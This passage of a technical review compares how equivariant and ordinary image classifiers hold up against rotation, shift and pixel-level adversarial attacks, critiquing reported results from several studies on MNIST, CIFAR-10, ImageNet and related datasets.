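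The attacks used rotations within 10° and shifts within 3 pixels. A further attack, stAdv, moves every pixel separately. It looks for the displacements w that minimize

$$L_{\text{adv}}(w) + \tau\,L_{\text{flow}}(w).$$

The first term is small when the network gives the wrong label the attacker wants, and the second is small when the deformation is mild. Dumont and colleagues set τ to 0.10 and ran one attack for every wrong label. The table shows the percentage of attempts that changed a correct label.

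| Dataset | Network | Error on unchanged images | Rotation | Shift | Both | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.68 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 92.6 |
| MNIST | Harmonic Network | 0.69 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 20.5 | 77.7 |
| MNIST | G-CNN | 0.55 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 80.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 8.9 | 77.9 | 88.8 | 88.4 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | G-CNN | 6.1 | 52.1 | 66.5 | 70.1 | 83.1 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 30.6 | 6.5 | 3.4 | 6.8 | – |
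| ImageNet | Oriented Response Network | 28.9 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 5.7 | – |

These figures are shares of attempts, not of images. If only one of 21 angles fools the network on a photograph, that photograph is averaged in as a success rate of less than 5%, although an attacker needs only that one angle. The low ImageNet figures therefore don't show that few images were vulnerable.

Rotation attacks succeeded four times as often on the Harmonic Network as on the ordinary network, even though the Harmonic Network is equivariant to rotation by any angle. It did even worse against shifts, so its weakness probably has little to do with rotation. It did better than the ordinary network against stAdv. Dumont and colleagues suggest this may be because it is equivariant to local rotations, but they did not test this. On CIFAR-10, stAdv was equally effective against both networks. The attack penalizes large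 deformations but sets no limit on them, so its success rate depends heavily on τ.

The CIFAR-10 figures for rotation and shift look too high. In Dumont and colleagues' test, combined attacks on the ordinary network succeeded 88.4% of the time, whereas Engstrom and colleagues found that an ordinary network still labeled 60.9% of images correctly after one random change from a wider range of angles. Success in Dumont and colleagues' test also hardly depended on the angle (the correlation was 0.07). Fewer than 20% of attacks on any bird photograph succeeded, so the rate for the other nine classes must have been above 95%. Dumont and colleagues conclude that the network had learned features of birds that barely change under these attacks, but the same numbers would result if the network answered "bird" to almost every transformed image, for example because of an error in preparing those images.

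### A second test at the same angles

Wang and Horne (2020), in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, attacked CIFAR-10 networks over the same range of angles and found a much smaller gap. They also tested a Spatial Transformer Network (STN), in which a small subnetwork estimates the image's transformation and undoes it before classification. The table gives worst-case accuracy (%) over 31 angles and, where shifts are included, 25 shifts.

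| Attack | Ordinary | G-CNN | STN | Ordinary, rotated training images | G-CNN, rotated training images | STN, rotated training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, ±10° | 81.0 | 83.6 | 84.1 | 83.2 | 87.6 | 87.7 |
| Rotation, ±30° | 36.8 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 58.8 | 75.4 | 86.1 |
| Rotation, ±10°, and shift | 63.3 | 68.2 | 70.5 | 67.8 | 75.7 | 77.0 |
| Rotation, ±30°, and shift | 15.3 | 19.4 | 19.9 | 35.4 | 53.2 | 67.5 |

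At least one rotation within 10° fooled the ordinary network on about 15% of the images it had labeled correctly, compared with 13% for the G-CNN. In Dumont and colleagues' test, the average success rate against the ordinary network was 78%, so at least 78% of images had a harmful angle. Differences in training may explain part of this gap, since Wang and Horne trained on images with random shifts, mirror flips, colour changes and rotations of up to 2°.

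The small gaps in the first row are weak evidence for the architecture. Wang and Horne tried two sizes and two learning rates for the equivariant networks and reported the best result for each attack, which favours those networks, though the ordinary network was a larger ResNet-50. With rotated training images, the gap at ±30° grows to almost 17 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due only to reporting the best results.

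The study mainly tested whether features that withstand pixel noise also withstand rotation. Earlier researchers had proposed that networks are vulnerable to noise because they rely on patterns that predict the label but can be reversed by tiny pixel changes, and had built a version of CIFAR-10 in which only noise-resistant patterns indicate the label. Networks trained on this version were less accurate under every spatial attack than those trained on the normal images. For rotations within 30°, accuracy fell from 36.8% to 24.9% for the ordinary network and from 41.7% to 27.0% for the G-CNN. Accuracy on unchanged images also fell by about ten points, but this doesn't account for the whole loss. Under attack, the ordinary network kept 39% of its unchanged-image accuracy when trained on normal images and 29% when trained on the noise-resistant version.

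Wang and Horne also tracked an ordinary network during training. As its accuracy rose, pixel attacks at first succeeded somewhat more often, but the success rate of rotation attacks stayed between 71% and 80%. They conclude that the explanation proposed for pixel noise does not apply to rotation, and leave the cause of the rotation errors open.

### Why might a quarter-turn network resist small rotations?

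Exact invariance to quarter turns does not cover the angles in between, so a network with this property could still classify an upright photograph as "dog" and the same photograph tilted by 5° as "cat". If a G-CNN does better at 5°, the improvement must come from what it learns from the data.

One conjecture is that sharing filters across orientations makes learning more efficient. Each filter learns from edges and textures in four orientations, so the network may generalize better to unfamiliar images in general, including slightly tilted ones. The results for shifts fit this idea, because rotation symmetry gives no additional protection against them. In Wang and Horne's test, the G-CNN's advantage at ±10° was 2.6 points against rotation alone and 4.8 points when the attacker could also shift the image. Dumont and colleagues' G-CNNs also did better than ordinary networks against shifts alone.

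Another possibility is that G-CNNs benefit from having more feature maps. Suppose an ordinary layer has C maps going in and C coming out, and a G-CNN layer has K filters in each of |G| orientations. With the same filter width, they have equally many parameters if

$$K^2|G| = C^2, \quad\text{so}\quad K|G| = C\sqrt{|G|}.$$

The group of quarter turns and reflections has 8 elements, which gives a G-CNN about 2.8 times as many feature maps as an ordinary network with the same number of parameters. Comparing the two therefore does not separate the effect of symmetry from that of width. Nobody appears to have run the control, an ordinary network with as many maps as the G-CNN.

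### Worst-case training on an ordinary network

An alternative to building in symmetry is to penalize an ordinary network whenever its output changes with the angle. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, compared this with specialized architectures. For each training image x with label y, their method draws ten random rotations and shifts and picks the copy x′ on which the network does worst. It then minimizes

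$$\ell(f(x'),y) + \lambda\,D\bigl(f(x'),f(x)\bigr),$$

where ℓ is the usual classification loss and D measures how much the two outputs differ. One choice for D is the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A cheaper variant uses a single random copy instead of the worst of ten.

The next table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over five training runs. The attack uses Engstrom and colleagues' 775-point grid, with rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 3 pixels. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

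| Network and training | CIFAR-10, unchanged | CIFAR-10, worst case | SVHN, unchanged | SVHN, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1 | 9.5 | 95.5 | 18.9 |
| G-CNN | 93.4 | 16.9 | 96.1 | 25.1 |
| Ordinary, random rotations | 89.9 | 58.3 | 94.0 | 82.6 |
| G-CNN, random rotations | 93.1 | 71.6 | 95.1 | 84.9 |
| Ordinary, random rotations and penalty | 89.3 | 73.5 | 96.2 | 90.7 |
| Ordinary, worst of ten | 91.8 | 71.2 | 96.0 | 90.4 |
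| Ordinary, worst of ten and penalty | 90.4 | 77.5 | 96.1 | 92.7 |

Replacing the ordinary network with a G-CNN raised worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7 points, and training the G-CNN with random rotations raised it by another 49. When both networks were trained with random rotations, the G-CNN was 13 points better, but the penalty alone was enough to close that gap for the ordinary network. On SVHN, an Equivariant Transformer Network, which converts rotation into a shift by changing coordinates, had a worst-case accuracy of 13.2% when trained without rotated images, lower than the ordinary network's, and 84.2% when trained with them.

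Yang and colleagues did not train a G-CNN with the penalty or on the worst of ten copies, so these results don't show that training makes the architecture unnecessary. They leave this combination to future work. They also chose λ by accuracy under the attack on the test set, which favours the penalized networks, although a wide range of values worked well.

Absolute accuracies also vary a lot between studies. For the G-CNN with rotated training images, Wang and Horne measured 53.2% under the same CIFAR-10 attack, 18 points less than Yang and colleagues did, even though Wang worked on both studies. In both, the G-CNN beat the ordinary network with similar training, by 13 and 18 points. Comparisons within a study are therefore more informative than comparisons between studies.

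Yang and colleagues also tested whether networks could undo the rotation and shift. They trained one network to estimate the angle and shift, and another to classify the corrected image. Worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 45% when they transformed the attacked image back. It was 83% when they instead subtracted the estimate from the known attack parameters and transformed the original image once by the difference. This second procedure can't serve as a defence because the attack parameters are unknown in practice. The accuracy gap comes from pixels that left the frame, black borders and repeated interpolation.

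### How much a grid search misses

The grid above has angles 2° apart, so it can miss angles in between that fool the network. Yang and colleagues repeated some of the CIFAR-10 tests with 7,500 combinations instead of 775. For a network trained on both unchanged images and the worst of ten copies, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 65.7%. With a penalty added, it fell from 75.9% to 74.6%. They also plotted the angles that fooled each network on 100 photographs. These angles were more scattered without the penalty, so a coarse grid is more likely to miss them.

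Gradient-based attacks again missed far more errors than grid search did. One CIFAR-10 network was 89.9% accurate under a gradient attack on the angle and shift, but 69.7% under grid search.

Random seeds are another source of error. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Yang and colleagues report a standard error of 0.66 points over five runs, so single runs typically differ from the average by about 1.5 points. Dumont and colleagues report no repeated runs, so chance could explain a small gap in their results, such as 1.2% versus 0.9% on MNIST, but not the 26-point gap on CIFAR-10.

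### Orbit mapping over the full circle

Gandikota and colleagues aimed for invariance to rotation by any angle, not just quarter turns, and tested all 360 whole-degree rotations. Their method, orbit mapping, is the canonicalization rule described earlier, which rotates each image until its average brightness gradient points upwards.

The CIFAR-10 results below are percentages averaged over five runs. "Average" is the mean accuracy over all angles with bilinear interpolation. The last three columns count an image as wrong if the network misclassifies it at any angle, and each uses a different method to fill in the rotated pixels. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel, and bicubic fits a smooth curve through a larger neighbourhood than bilinear uses.

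| Training | Orbit mapping | Unchanged | Average | Worst, nearest | Worst, bilinear | Worst, bicubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 94.0 | 40.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Random rotations | No | 85.5 | 76.0 | 45.5 | 44.7 | 50.5 |
| Worst of ten and penalty | No | 71.3 | 70.3 | 34.0 | 52.3 | 52.6 |
| Standard | Yes | 88.0 | 84.1 | 34.6 | 68.6 | 74.5 |
| Random rotations | Yes | 85.4 | 81.8 | 66.2 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
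| Random rotations, mixed interpolation | Yes | 86.7 | 85.3 | 61.8 | 75.3 | 77.3 |

Training with random rotations but without orbit mapping gives a respectable average accuracy of 76.0%, but the network mislabels more than two fifths of the images it gets right at a typical angle when they are rotated to some other angle. Worst-of-ten training, which did very well within 30°, reached only 52.3% over the full circle and lowered accuracy on unchanged images by over 20 points. Part of the reason may be that ten random draws cover the full circle much more thinly than a 60° range.

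On a continuous plane, orbit mapping would make accuracy on unchanged images, average accuracy and worst-case accuracy equal. The drop from 88.0% to 68.6% in the fourth row is therefore due to pixels and image borders. An attacker can also choose the interpolation method. Nearest-neighbour interpolation lowers that network's worst-case accuracy to 34.6%, so its accuracy against an attacker who can use any of the three methods is at most 34.6%. Training on random rotations raises this upper bound to 66.2%.

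Gandikota and colleagues point out that such artifacts are more common in tests than in practice, because a tilted camera samples the scene once, whereas a test resamples an existing image. Their point-cloud experiment supports the view that the grid is the cause. A classifier trained on randomly rotated clouds was 72.9% accurate on average and 28.9% in the worst case, and aligning the clouds eliminated this gap.

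The benefit of orbit mapping also depends on whether the photographs have a natural upright position. On HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images with no such position, a standard network had a worst-case accuracy of 82.5%. Orbit mapping with random rotations raised it to 88.6%, while the best result from worst-case training was 86.4%. On CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, orbit mapping raised worst-case accuracy from 8.1% to 58.8% but lowered accuracy on unchanged images from 77.4% to 71.2%.

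### Do larger models resist rotation better?

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* tested 18 ImageNet classifiers against combinations of rotations within 20°, shifts within 22.4 pixels and scaling within 10%. None of the classifiers has built-in rotation symmetry. GeoRobust, the search program also used in the runway tests, found the attacks by repeatedly dividing the range of transformations into smaller boxes. The table shows ten of the 18 models. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, here 16 or 32 pixels wide. BEiT is a ViT that was first trained to fill in hidden patches.

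| Model | Parameters (millions) | Unchanged (%) | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gMLP | 19 | 78.0 | 40.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 22 | 64.4 | 10.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 78.4 | 54.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 79.4 | 53.8 |
| BEiT | 65 | 83.8 | 56.4 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69 | 81.6 | 49.4 |
| ViT, 16-pixel patches | 86 | 81.4 | 41.2 |
| ViT, 32-pixel patches | 88 | 75.6 | 23.4 |
| Large BEiT | 230 | 85.6 | 65.6 |
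| Large ViT, 16-pixel patches | 300 | 83.4 | 49.2 |

The paper concludes that models with more parameters are more robust, and that depth helps more than width. The evidence for the first claim is weak, because the rank correlation between size and accuracy under attack across all 18 models is about 0.23, which could easily arise by chance with so few models. Size does help within the BEiT and ViT families, but among the ResNets, accuracy under attack jumps by 43 points between two models of similar size and then stays flat as the parameters more than double. The weaker of those two, ResNet-34, was also 14 points worse on unchanged images, so differences in training may matter more than size.

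GeoRobust also reports a "verified" accuracy, 58.2% for the large BEiT, but this isn't a certificate. The program takes the lowest margin found and subtracts the largest slope measured times the size of the surrounding box. With a margin of 0.3, a slope of 2 and a box that extends 0.1 from its centre, the estimated minimum is 0.1, so the image counts as verified. But if the true slope between the tested points is 4, the margin could be as low as −0.1. The true minimum may also lie in a different box.

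Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found a clearer effect of size across 36 vision models. A tenfold increase in parameters lowered the attack success rate by about 13 points on average, and a tenfold increase in training data lowered it by about 3. Their attacks were masks, image corruptions and style changes, so robustness to them may not carry over to rotation. DINOv2, a model trained without labels, was the most robust in that study, but in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* its internal features changed more with rotation than those of the three other models compared. This is only a hint that robustness doesn't carry over, because features can change without changing the label.

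### Recent tests use averages

Most recent work on rotation and large pretrained models reports averages over a few fixed angles. In *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models (2023)*, a small equivariant network picks one of eight orientations, 45° apart, and turns the image before it goes to a pretrained classifier. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, this raised average accuracy over the eight rotations from 57.8% to 95.3%, but lowered accuracy on unchanged images from 97.0% to 96.2%.

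An average accuracy of 95.3% over the eight angles means that 4.7% of all pairs of image and angle are misclassified. If each affected image fails at only one angle, up to 37.5% of images have a harmful angle. Worst-case accuracy over these angles could therefore be anywhere from 62.5% to 95.3%.

*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces FoCAL, a method that needs no extra training. It tries eight orientations of an image, 45° apart, and keeps the one that two large pretrained models, CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion, score as most typical. A small ResNet on CIFAR-10 classified 72.1% of rotated images correctly with FoCAL, 72.0% when trained on rotated images instead, and 73.2% with both. An attacker can also choose angles between the eight that FoCAL tries. If an image is tilted by 22.5°, every candidate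 is at least 22.5° from upright, so the classifier still receives a tilted image.

*Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks (2026)* builds quarter-turn symmetry into VMamba, a recent type of network that processes image patches in sequence. On 100 ImageNet classes, training the ordinary version on rotations from the full circle lowered its accuracy on upright images by 1.5 points and left it 85.0% to 86.5% accurate at the four quarter turns. The equivariant version was 88.4% to 88.6% accurate at those turns, however strongly the training images were rotated. The architecture is designed to be invariant at these angles, so the results don't show how accurate it would be at 10° or 20°. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* tests equivariant CNNs against pixel attacks and image corruptions. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have searched for the worst rotation of each image with a rotation-equivariant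 classifier.

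## Does built-in symmetry help or hurt against pixel-level attacks?

An exactly invariant network is equally easy to fool at every orientation in its group, but symmetry alone doesn't determine how easy it is to fool. Researchers have reported that built-in symmetry helps, hurts or has no effect. The evidence that it hurts includes a proof, but only for shifts and very simple classifiers. Most experiments on rotation measure the effect of training on rotated images rather than the effect of the architecture. The results that most favor symmetry come from tests with attacks that may have been too weak.

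### A test that could not separate the networks

Most of the pixel attacks in these studies follow the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change to the image makes the classifier's answer worse fastest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step and changes every pixel by ε:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x),y)\bigr).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and takes many small steps, which usually makes it stronger than a single-step attack. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the label, with no fixed limit on its size.

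In their 2018 study, Dumont and colleagues tested two pixel-level attacks, FGSM and DeepFool, as well as rotation attacks. The pixel-level attacks completely fooled the classifiers in almost every case, so the researchers concluded that rotation equivariance adds no significant robustness against them. They give no success rates or attack strengths.

Success rates are also a poor measure of robustness here. If DeepFool needs a change of length 0.2 to fool one network and 0.4 to fool another, it succeeds every time against both, although the second network is twice as robust. The test shows that these architectures don't stop pixel attacks, but it could easily have missed a moderate difference in robustness.

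### Equal robustness at every orientation

If a classifier is exactly invariant to quarter turns, a pixel-noise certificate for an image also holds for every quarter turn of that image. Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2020) point out in *Invariance vs. Robustness of Neural Networks* that attacks carry over in the same way. If a pixel change fools the classifier on an upright image, the same change turned by 90° fools it on the turned image. Invariance therefore makes an attack's success rate equal on upright and turned images but doesn't lower it. For example, an attack that can fool the classifier on 90% of upright images can also fool it on 90% of the turned ones.

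### One white dot and one black dot

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) proves that invariance to shifts can make a linear classifier much easier to fool. Such a classifier multiplies each of the d pixel values by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The shifts wrap around at the edges, and the classifier must give all shifted copies of an image the same label.

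Over all the shifts, every pixel value visits every position once. The average of the weighted sum is therefore

$$\frac{1}{d}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_i x_i\Bigr),$$

which depends on the image only through its total brightness. If all copies of one class lie on one side of the boundary and all copies of the other class lie on the other side, the averages must do so too. A shift-invariant linear classifier can therefore separate two classes only by their mean brightness.

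A grey image with every pixel at 0 can have one pixel changed to either white (+1) or black (−1). The two resulting images are a Euclidean distance of 2 apart. An ordinary linear classifier can put its boundary halfway between them, so an attacker needs a change of length 1, which is enough to erase the dot.

With shift invariance, the boundary has to separate the images by brightness alone. The margin, here the distance between the classes measured at right angles to the boundary, falls from 2 to

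$$\frac{2}{\sqrt d}.$$

For a 28×28 image, √d is 28 and the margin is about 0.07. Darkening every pixel by slightly more than 1/784, a change of length 0.036, turns the answer from white to black, even though the image still plainly shows a white dot. For a 224×224 image, a change of length 0.0045 is enough.

Singla and colleagues extend the result to some neural networks. Under technical assumptions, an infinitely wide two-layer convolutional network that averages over all positions learns the same boundary from the two images. A fully connected network, which has a separate weight for every pixel and no built-in shift invariance, keeps the larger margin. Real finite-width networks behaved much as the theory predicted.

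But not every shift-invariant classifier is this fragile. One shift-invariant rule adds the values of the brightest and darkest pixels and answers "white" if the sum is positive. To flip its answer, an attacker needs a change of length about 0.71 at any image size, such as lowering the dot to 0.5 and another pixel to −0.5.

No shift-invariant classifier can achieve a radius above 0.71 on both images, because a white dot in one place and a black dot in another are only √2 apart and the boundary must pass between them. Invariance therefore reduces the best possible radius from 1 to 0.71, and the linear boundary causes the rest of the loss.

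### When a classifier ignores too much

The same reasoning applies to other symmetries. An invariant classifier has to separate each image from every transformed copy of the images in other classes. If one of those copies lies very close to the image, as an upside-down 9 does to a 6, the classifier can't be both correct and robust there.

A classifier can also be too robust without any built-in symmetry. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) deals with changes that alter what an image shows but not the classifier's answer. For example, a bar of six white pixels might turn a handwritten 1 into a 7. The Euclidean length of this change is √6, or about 2.4. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere within a radius of 2.5 around the 1 must therefore get at least one of the two images wrong.

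A larger certified radius helps only if every image inside the ball has the same true label. If some don't, the certificate wrongly guarantees the same prediction for them. An orbit-based certificate would repeat that error around every transformed copy of the original image, because it extends the ball to each copy.

### Shift invariance on real images

Singla and colleagues also tested whether shift invariance makes networks easier to fool on real data. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), shift-invariant convolutional networks and fully connected networks had similar accuracy on unchanged images, but the fully connected networks were more accurate under PGD attacks, especially when the attacks were stronger.

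The best-controlled experiment varied only the padding in networks with one convolutional layer of 1,000 filters, each as large as the MNIST image. Without padding, a filter fits in just one place, so the network is fully connected. With more wrap-around padding, the filters slide over more positions and the network becomes more invariant to shifts. The share of images that kept their label after a random shift rose from 18% without padding to 98% with the most padding, while robustness to PGD fell.

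The other comparisons use standard networks. The table shows how often their labels survived shifts, in per cent.

| Dataset | Less invariant networks | More invariant networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Sparse fully connected network, 29; AlexNet, 35 | ResNets, above 75 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, 78 | Other convolutional networks, above 85 |
| ImageNet | Two vision transformers, 78 and 84 | Two ResNets, 87 and 88 |

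In each row, the less invariant networks were more robust to PGD. This is weaker evidence than the padding experiment because the networks differ in many ways besides invariance. AlexNet, for instance, is an early network with large fully connected layers, and it was less accurate than the ResNets on unchanged CIFAR-10 images.

Invariance improved robustness in one experiment with artificial signals of 2,000 values each. The next table gives the average length of the change needed to fool a network trained on 50 signals per class.

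| Signals | Fully connected | Shift-invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at right angles to each other | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Waves of different frequencies | 0.129 | 0.272 |

Shifting a wave gives a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, which belong to the same class, so the shifted copies add no new directions to the data. Shifted copies of a random signal, however, spread over all 2,000 dimensions and can come closer to the other class. Singla and colleagues tentatively conclude that shift invariance harms robustness when it reduces the margin between classes. A further experiment suggested that the margin predicts robustness better than the number of dimensions does.

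### What happens when networks train on rotations

Kamath and colleagues tested ordinary networks and G-CNNs in their 2020 paper, and again in 2021 on more datasets. They trained the networks on random rotations from increasingly wide ranges, up to ±180°, and then attacked them with PGD. In both kinds of network, labels became more stable under rotation but less stable under pixel attacks.

The loss was largest on MNIST. According to the supplement to *Can we have it all?* (2021), an ordinary network's accuracy under PGD with ε = 0.3 fell from about 65% when trained without rotated images to 20% when trained on the full range of rotations. The 65% is high for a network without adversarial training, perhaps because ε applies to rescaled pixel values, but the comparison between training ranges still holds. DeepFool also needed smaller changes to fool networks trained on wider rotations, including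 the G-CNNs.

These results don't show that built-in invariance does harm. The MNIST G-CNN has a fully connected layer after its last convolutions, and its published list of layers includes no pooling over orientations, so its prediction can change after a quarter turn. Most of its invariance therefore had to come from training. The 2020 paper describes the plots for the two kinds of network as very similar.

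Kamath and colleagues also tested how adversarial training, in which a network trains on images that an attack has altered, affects robustness to rotation. The stronger the attack in training, the less often the network gave an image the same label after a random rotation.

In *Can we have it all?* (2021), Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues then tried to get both kinds of robustness at once. The table below gives the accuracies they reported, in per cent, for an ordinary network (VGG16) on CIFAR-10. Rotations are random angles within ±180°, and PGD has a strength of 8 on the 0–255 scale.

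| Training | Unchanged | Rotated | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9 | 34.0 | 0.1 |
| Rotations | 85.0 | 83.8 | 0.0 |
| PGD | 80.1 | 33.1 | 44.9 |
| PGD on rotated images | 54.6 | 53.7 | 32.8 |
| PGD, then rotations | 85.5 | 84.0 | 0.0 |
| Rotations, then PGD | 81.0 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| PGD on rotated images, gradually harder | 65.0 | 61.4 | 36.0 |
| Rotations, then PGD on rotated images, gradually harder | 66.6 | 63.0 | 37.2 |

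Training for one goal after the other doesn't work, because the second stage undoes the gains from the first. Gradual training, which widens the rotations from ±120° to ±180° while increasing the attack from 2 to 8 steps, works better. It beats training at full difficulty from the start in all three columns, but still falls well short of the best result for each kind of robustness.

Adding rotations to PGD training lowers accuracy under PGD by 12 points, from 44.9% to 32.8%, but it also lowers accuracy on unchanged images by 25 points. Under attack, the network trained without rotations keeps 56% of its accuracy on unchanged images, and the one trained with rotations keeps 60%. The lower accuracy under PGD may therefore reflect a harder learning task rather than a more fragile network. The evidence is mixed, however, because adding rotations to TRADES, another form of adversarial training,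 lowered this share from 59% to 48%.

PGD training also hardly changed accuracy on rotated images, which fell from 34.0% to 33.1%. But that accuracy was already low, so a trade-off would be hard to see here.

Kamath and colleagues support the trade-off with a theorem about an artificial dataset. One feature agrees with the label with probability p, and many weak features indicate the label only in combination. A small attack can reverse all the weak features. If the classifier's accuracy on randomly transformed inputs is s, its accuracy under attack is at most

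$$1-\frac{1-p}{p}\,s.$$

With p = 0.6 and s = 0.9, this is 40%. The proof takes an earlier trade-off between ordinary accuracy and pixel robustness and applies it to the transformed inputs. The same bound holds if s is accuracy on unchanged inputs, so the theorem doesn't show that invariance reduces pixel robustness any more than accuracy alone does.

### The trade-off depends on the kind of deformation

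Sun, Li and Lin (2021) found in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* that pixel robustness conflicts with robustness to rotation but not with robustness to local deformation. They trained networks against PGD with different numbers of steps on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a set of object photographs. As the number of steps grew, accuracy tended to fall under attacks that rotate and shift the whole image, but rose steadily under flow-based attacks, which, like stAdv, move each pixel separately.

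Sun and colleagues counted only images that each network labeled correctly before the attack, so lower accuracy on unchanged images can't explain the fall, though it might in the CIFAR-10 results above. They also measured which pixels most influence each network's scores. PGD training made networks rely on a few pixels around an object's outline, while training against rotations and shifts spread the influence over more of the image.

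Because these goals conflict, Sun and colleagues look for Pareto-optimal compromises, where improving one kind of robustness must worsen another kind or ordinary accuracy. Their method, Pareto adversarial training, optimizes these goals together and produces a range of such compromises. Which one to choose depends on which attacks matter most in use.

*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reports a similar difficulty. In every setting but one, networks trained with its best joint method were less robust than networks specialized for a single threat. The exception was an attack that combined pixel noise with rotation and shift.

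### Robustness without adversarial training?

*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (October 2025) makes the strongest case that symmetry helps. The study compares several ways of adding equivariant layers to a convolutional network, none of them with adversarial training:

- The parallel rotation design splits the first layer into an ordinary branch and a branch that is equivariant to quarter turns, and joins their outputs.
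- A larger parallel design adds a third branch for changes of scale.
- The weighted design has the same three branches but adds their outputs with learned weights.
- The cascaded design places ordinary and equivariant layers one after the other.
- The fully equivariant design uses equivariant layers throughout.

On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the ordinary network was 2.5% accurate under a PGD attack with ε = 0.01. The parallel design with a rotation branch reached 24.7%, and the one with rotation and scale branches reached 29.6%. At ε = 0.04, these two designs fell to 3.8% and 6.0%.

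The fully equivariant network did much better on CIFAR-10. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of an ordinary network after adversarial training.

| ε | Equivariant, FGSM | Equivariant, PGD | Adversarially trained, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 67.0 |
| 0.03 | 67.1 | 52.4 | 54.0 |
| 0.05 | 60.2 | 37.8 | 42.1 |
| 0.10 | 44.9 | 12.5 | – |

If these figures hold up against stronger attacks, symmetry provides almost as much robustness as adversarial training, without its computational cost.

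The other designs show that equivariant layers alone are not enough. With ten layers, the cascaded and weighted designs were less than 15% accurate under FGSM and close to 0% under PGD at the higher strengths. The next table gives average accuracies (%) on CIFAR-10C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 19 kinds of corruption such as fog, blur and noise. An attack, not named in the paper's table, was added to the corruption.

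| Design | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| Parallel, rotation | 13.6 | 3.3 |
| Parallel, rotation and scale | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Weighted | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Cascaded | 2.8 | 0.1 |

At ε = 0.01, the parallel rotation design beat the ordinary network on all 19 kinds of corruption, while the other three equivariant designs did worse on all 19. The design with both branches had been the most robust on uncorrupted images, and the paper doesn't explain the reversal. These differences can't come from symmetry alone, because all four designs have a quarter-turn branch or layer.

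### Does the theory explain the gains?

The theoretical argument in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* uses CLEVER, which estimates the robust radius as

$$\frac{\text{lead of the correct class}}{\text{largest gradient of that lead nearby}}.$$

As noted earlier, this estimate is not a certificate, although the paper calls it one.

The paper proves that under exact symmetry the gradient has the same length at every point of an orbit, but that length can be large. If the lead is 1 and the gradient has length 100 at all four quarter turns, the estimated radius is 0.01 at each. This agrees with Kamath and colleagues' result that an invariant classifier is equally easy to fool at every orientation.

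A second argument is that equivariance makes the network less sensitive to changes along the orbit. Quarter turns give at most four separate images, so an image cannot move gradually along the orbit. Rotation by every angle would make the orbit a curve, with a single direction at each point. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an attacker could still use the other 3,071 directions. The paper's own theorem states that the gradient can vary much more in those directions.

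Averaging over the group could reduce the gradient in another way. Suppose a network averages its scores over four quarter turns, and the four gradients, turned back to the upright position, each have length 10 and are at right angles to one another. Their average has length 5, so the estimated radius doubles if the correct class keeps the same lead. But averaging can also reduce the lead, and if the four gradients point the same way, their average still has length 10. Whether averaging helps a particular network therefore has to be tested.

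### Were the attacks strong enough?

A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. At ε = 0.10, the fully equivariant CIFAR-10 network was 44.9% accurate under FGSM but only 12.5% under PGD, although both attacks could change each pixel by the same amount.

PGD can also miss harmful changes, for example if it takes too few steps or if the gradients near the image give little information about the decision boundary. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* doesn't report the number of PGD steps and includes no stronger attack. Kamath and colleagues did test a longer attack on their PGD-trained network without rotations. Increasing PGD from 10 to 100 steps lowered accuracy only from 45.1% to 43.3%, so their original 10-step attack was nearly as strong as the longer one.

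The equivariant network's high accuracy is another reason for caution. At ε = 0.03, or about 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, it was 52.4% accurate under PGD without training on attacked images. Kamath and colleagues' VGG16 reached 44.9% at nearly the same attack strength with adversarial training and 0.1% without it. If both studies measure ε on the same pixel scale, symmetry would have to account for a gain of about 50 points. Testing the network against PGD with more steps and several random starts, and against attacks that don't use gradients, would show how much of that gain is real.

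## What does each guarantee cost in accuracy and computation?

Exact invariance gives no guarantee on images rotated by angles between quarter turns. For these angles, smoothing and verification reach similar certified accuracies on CIFAR-10. Verification has been faster on small networks, but only smoothing has produced certificates for full-size ImageNet photographs.

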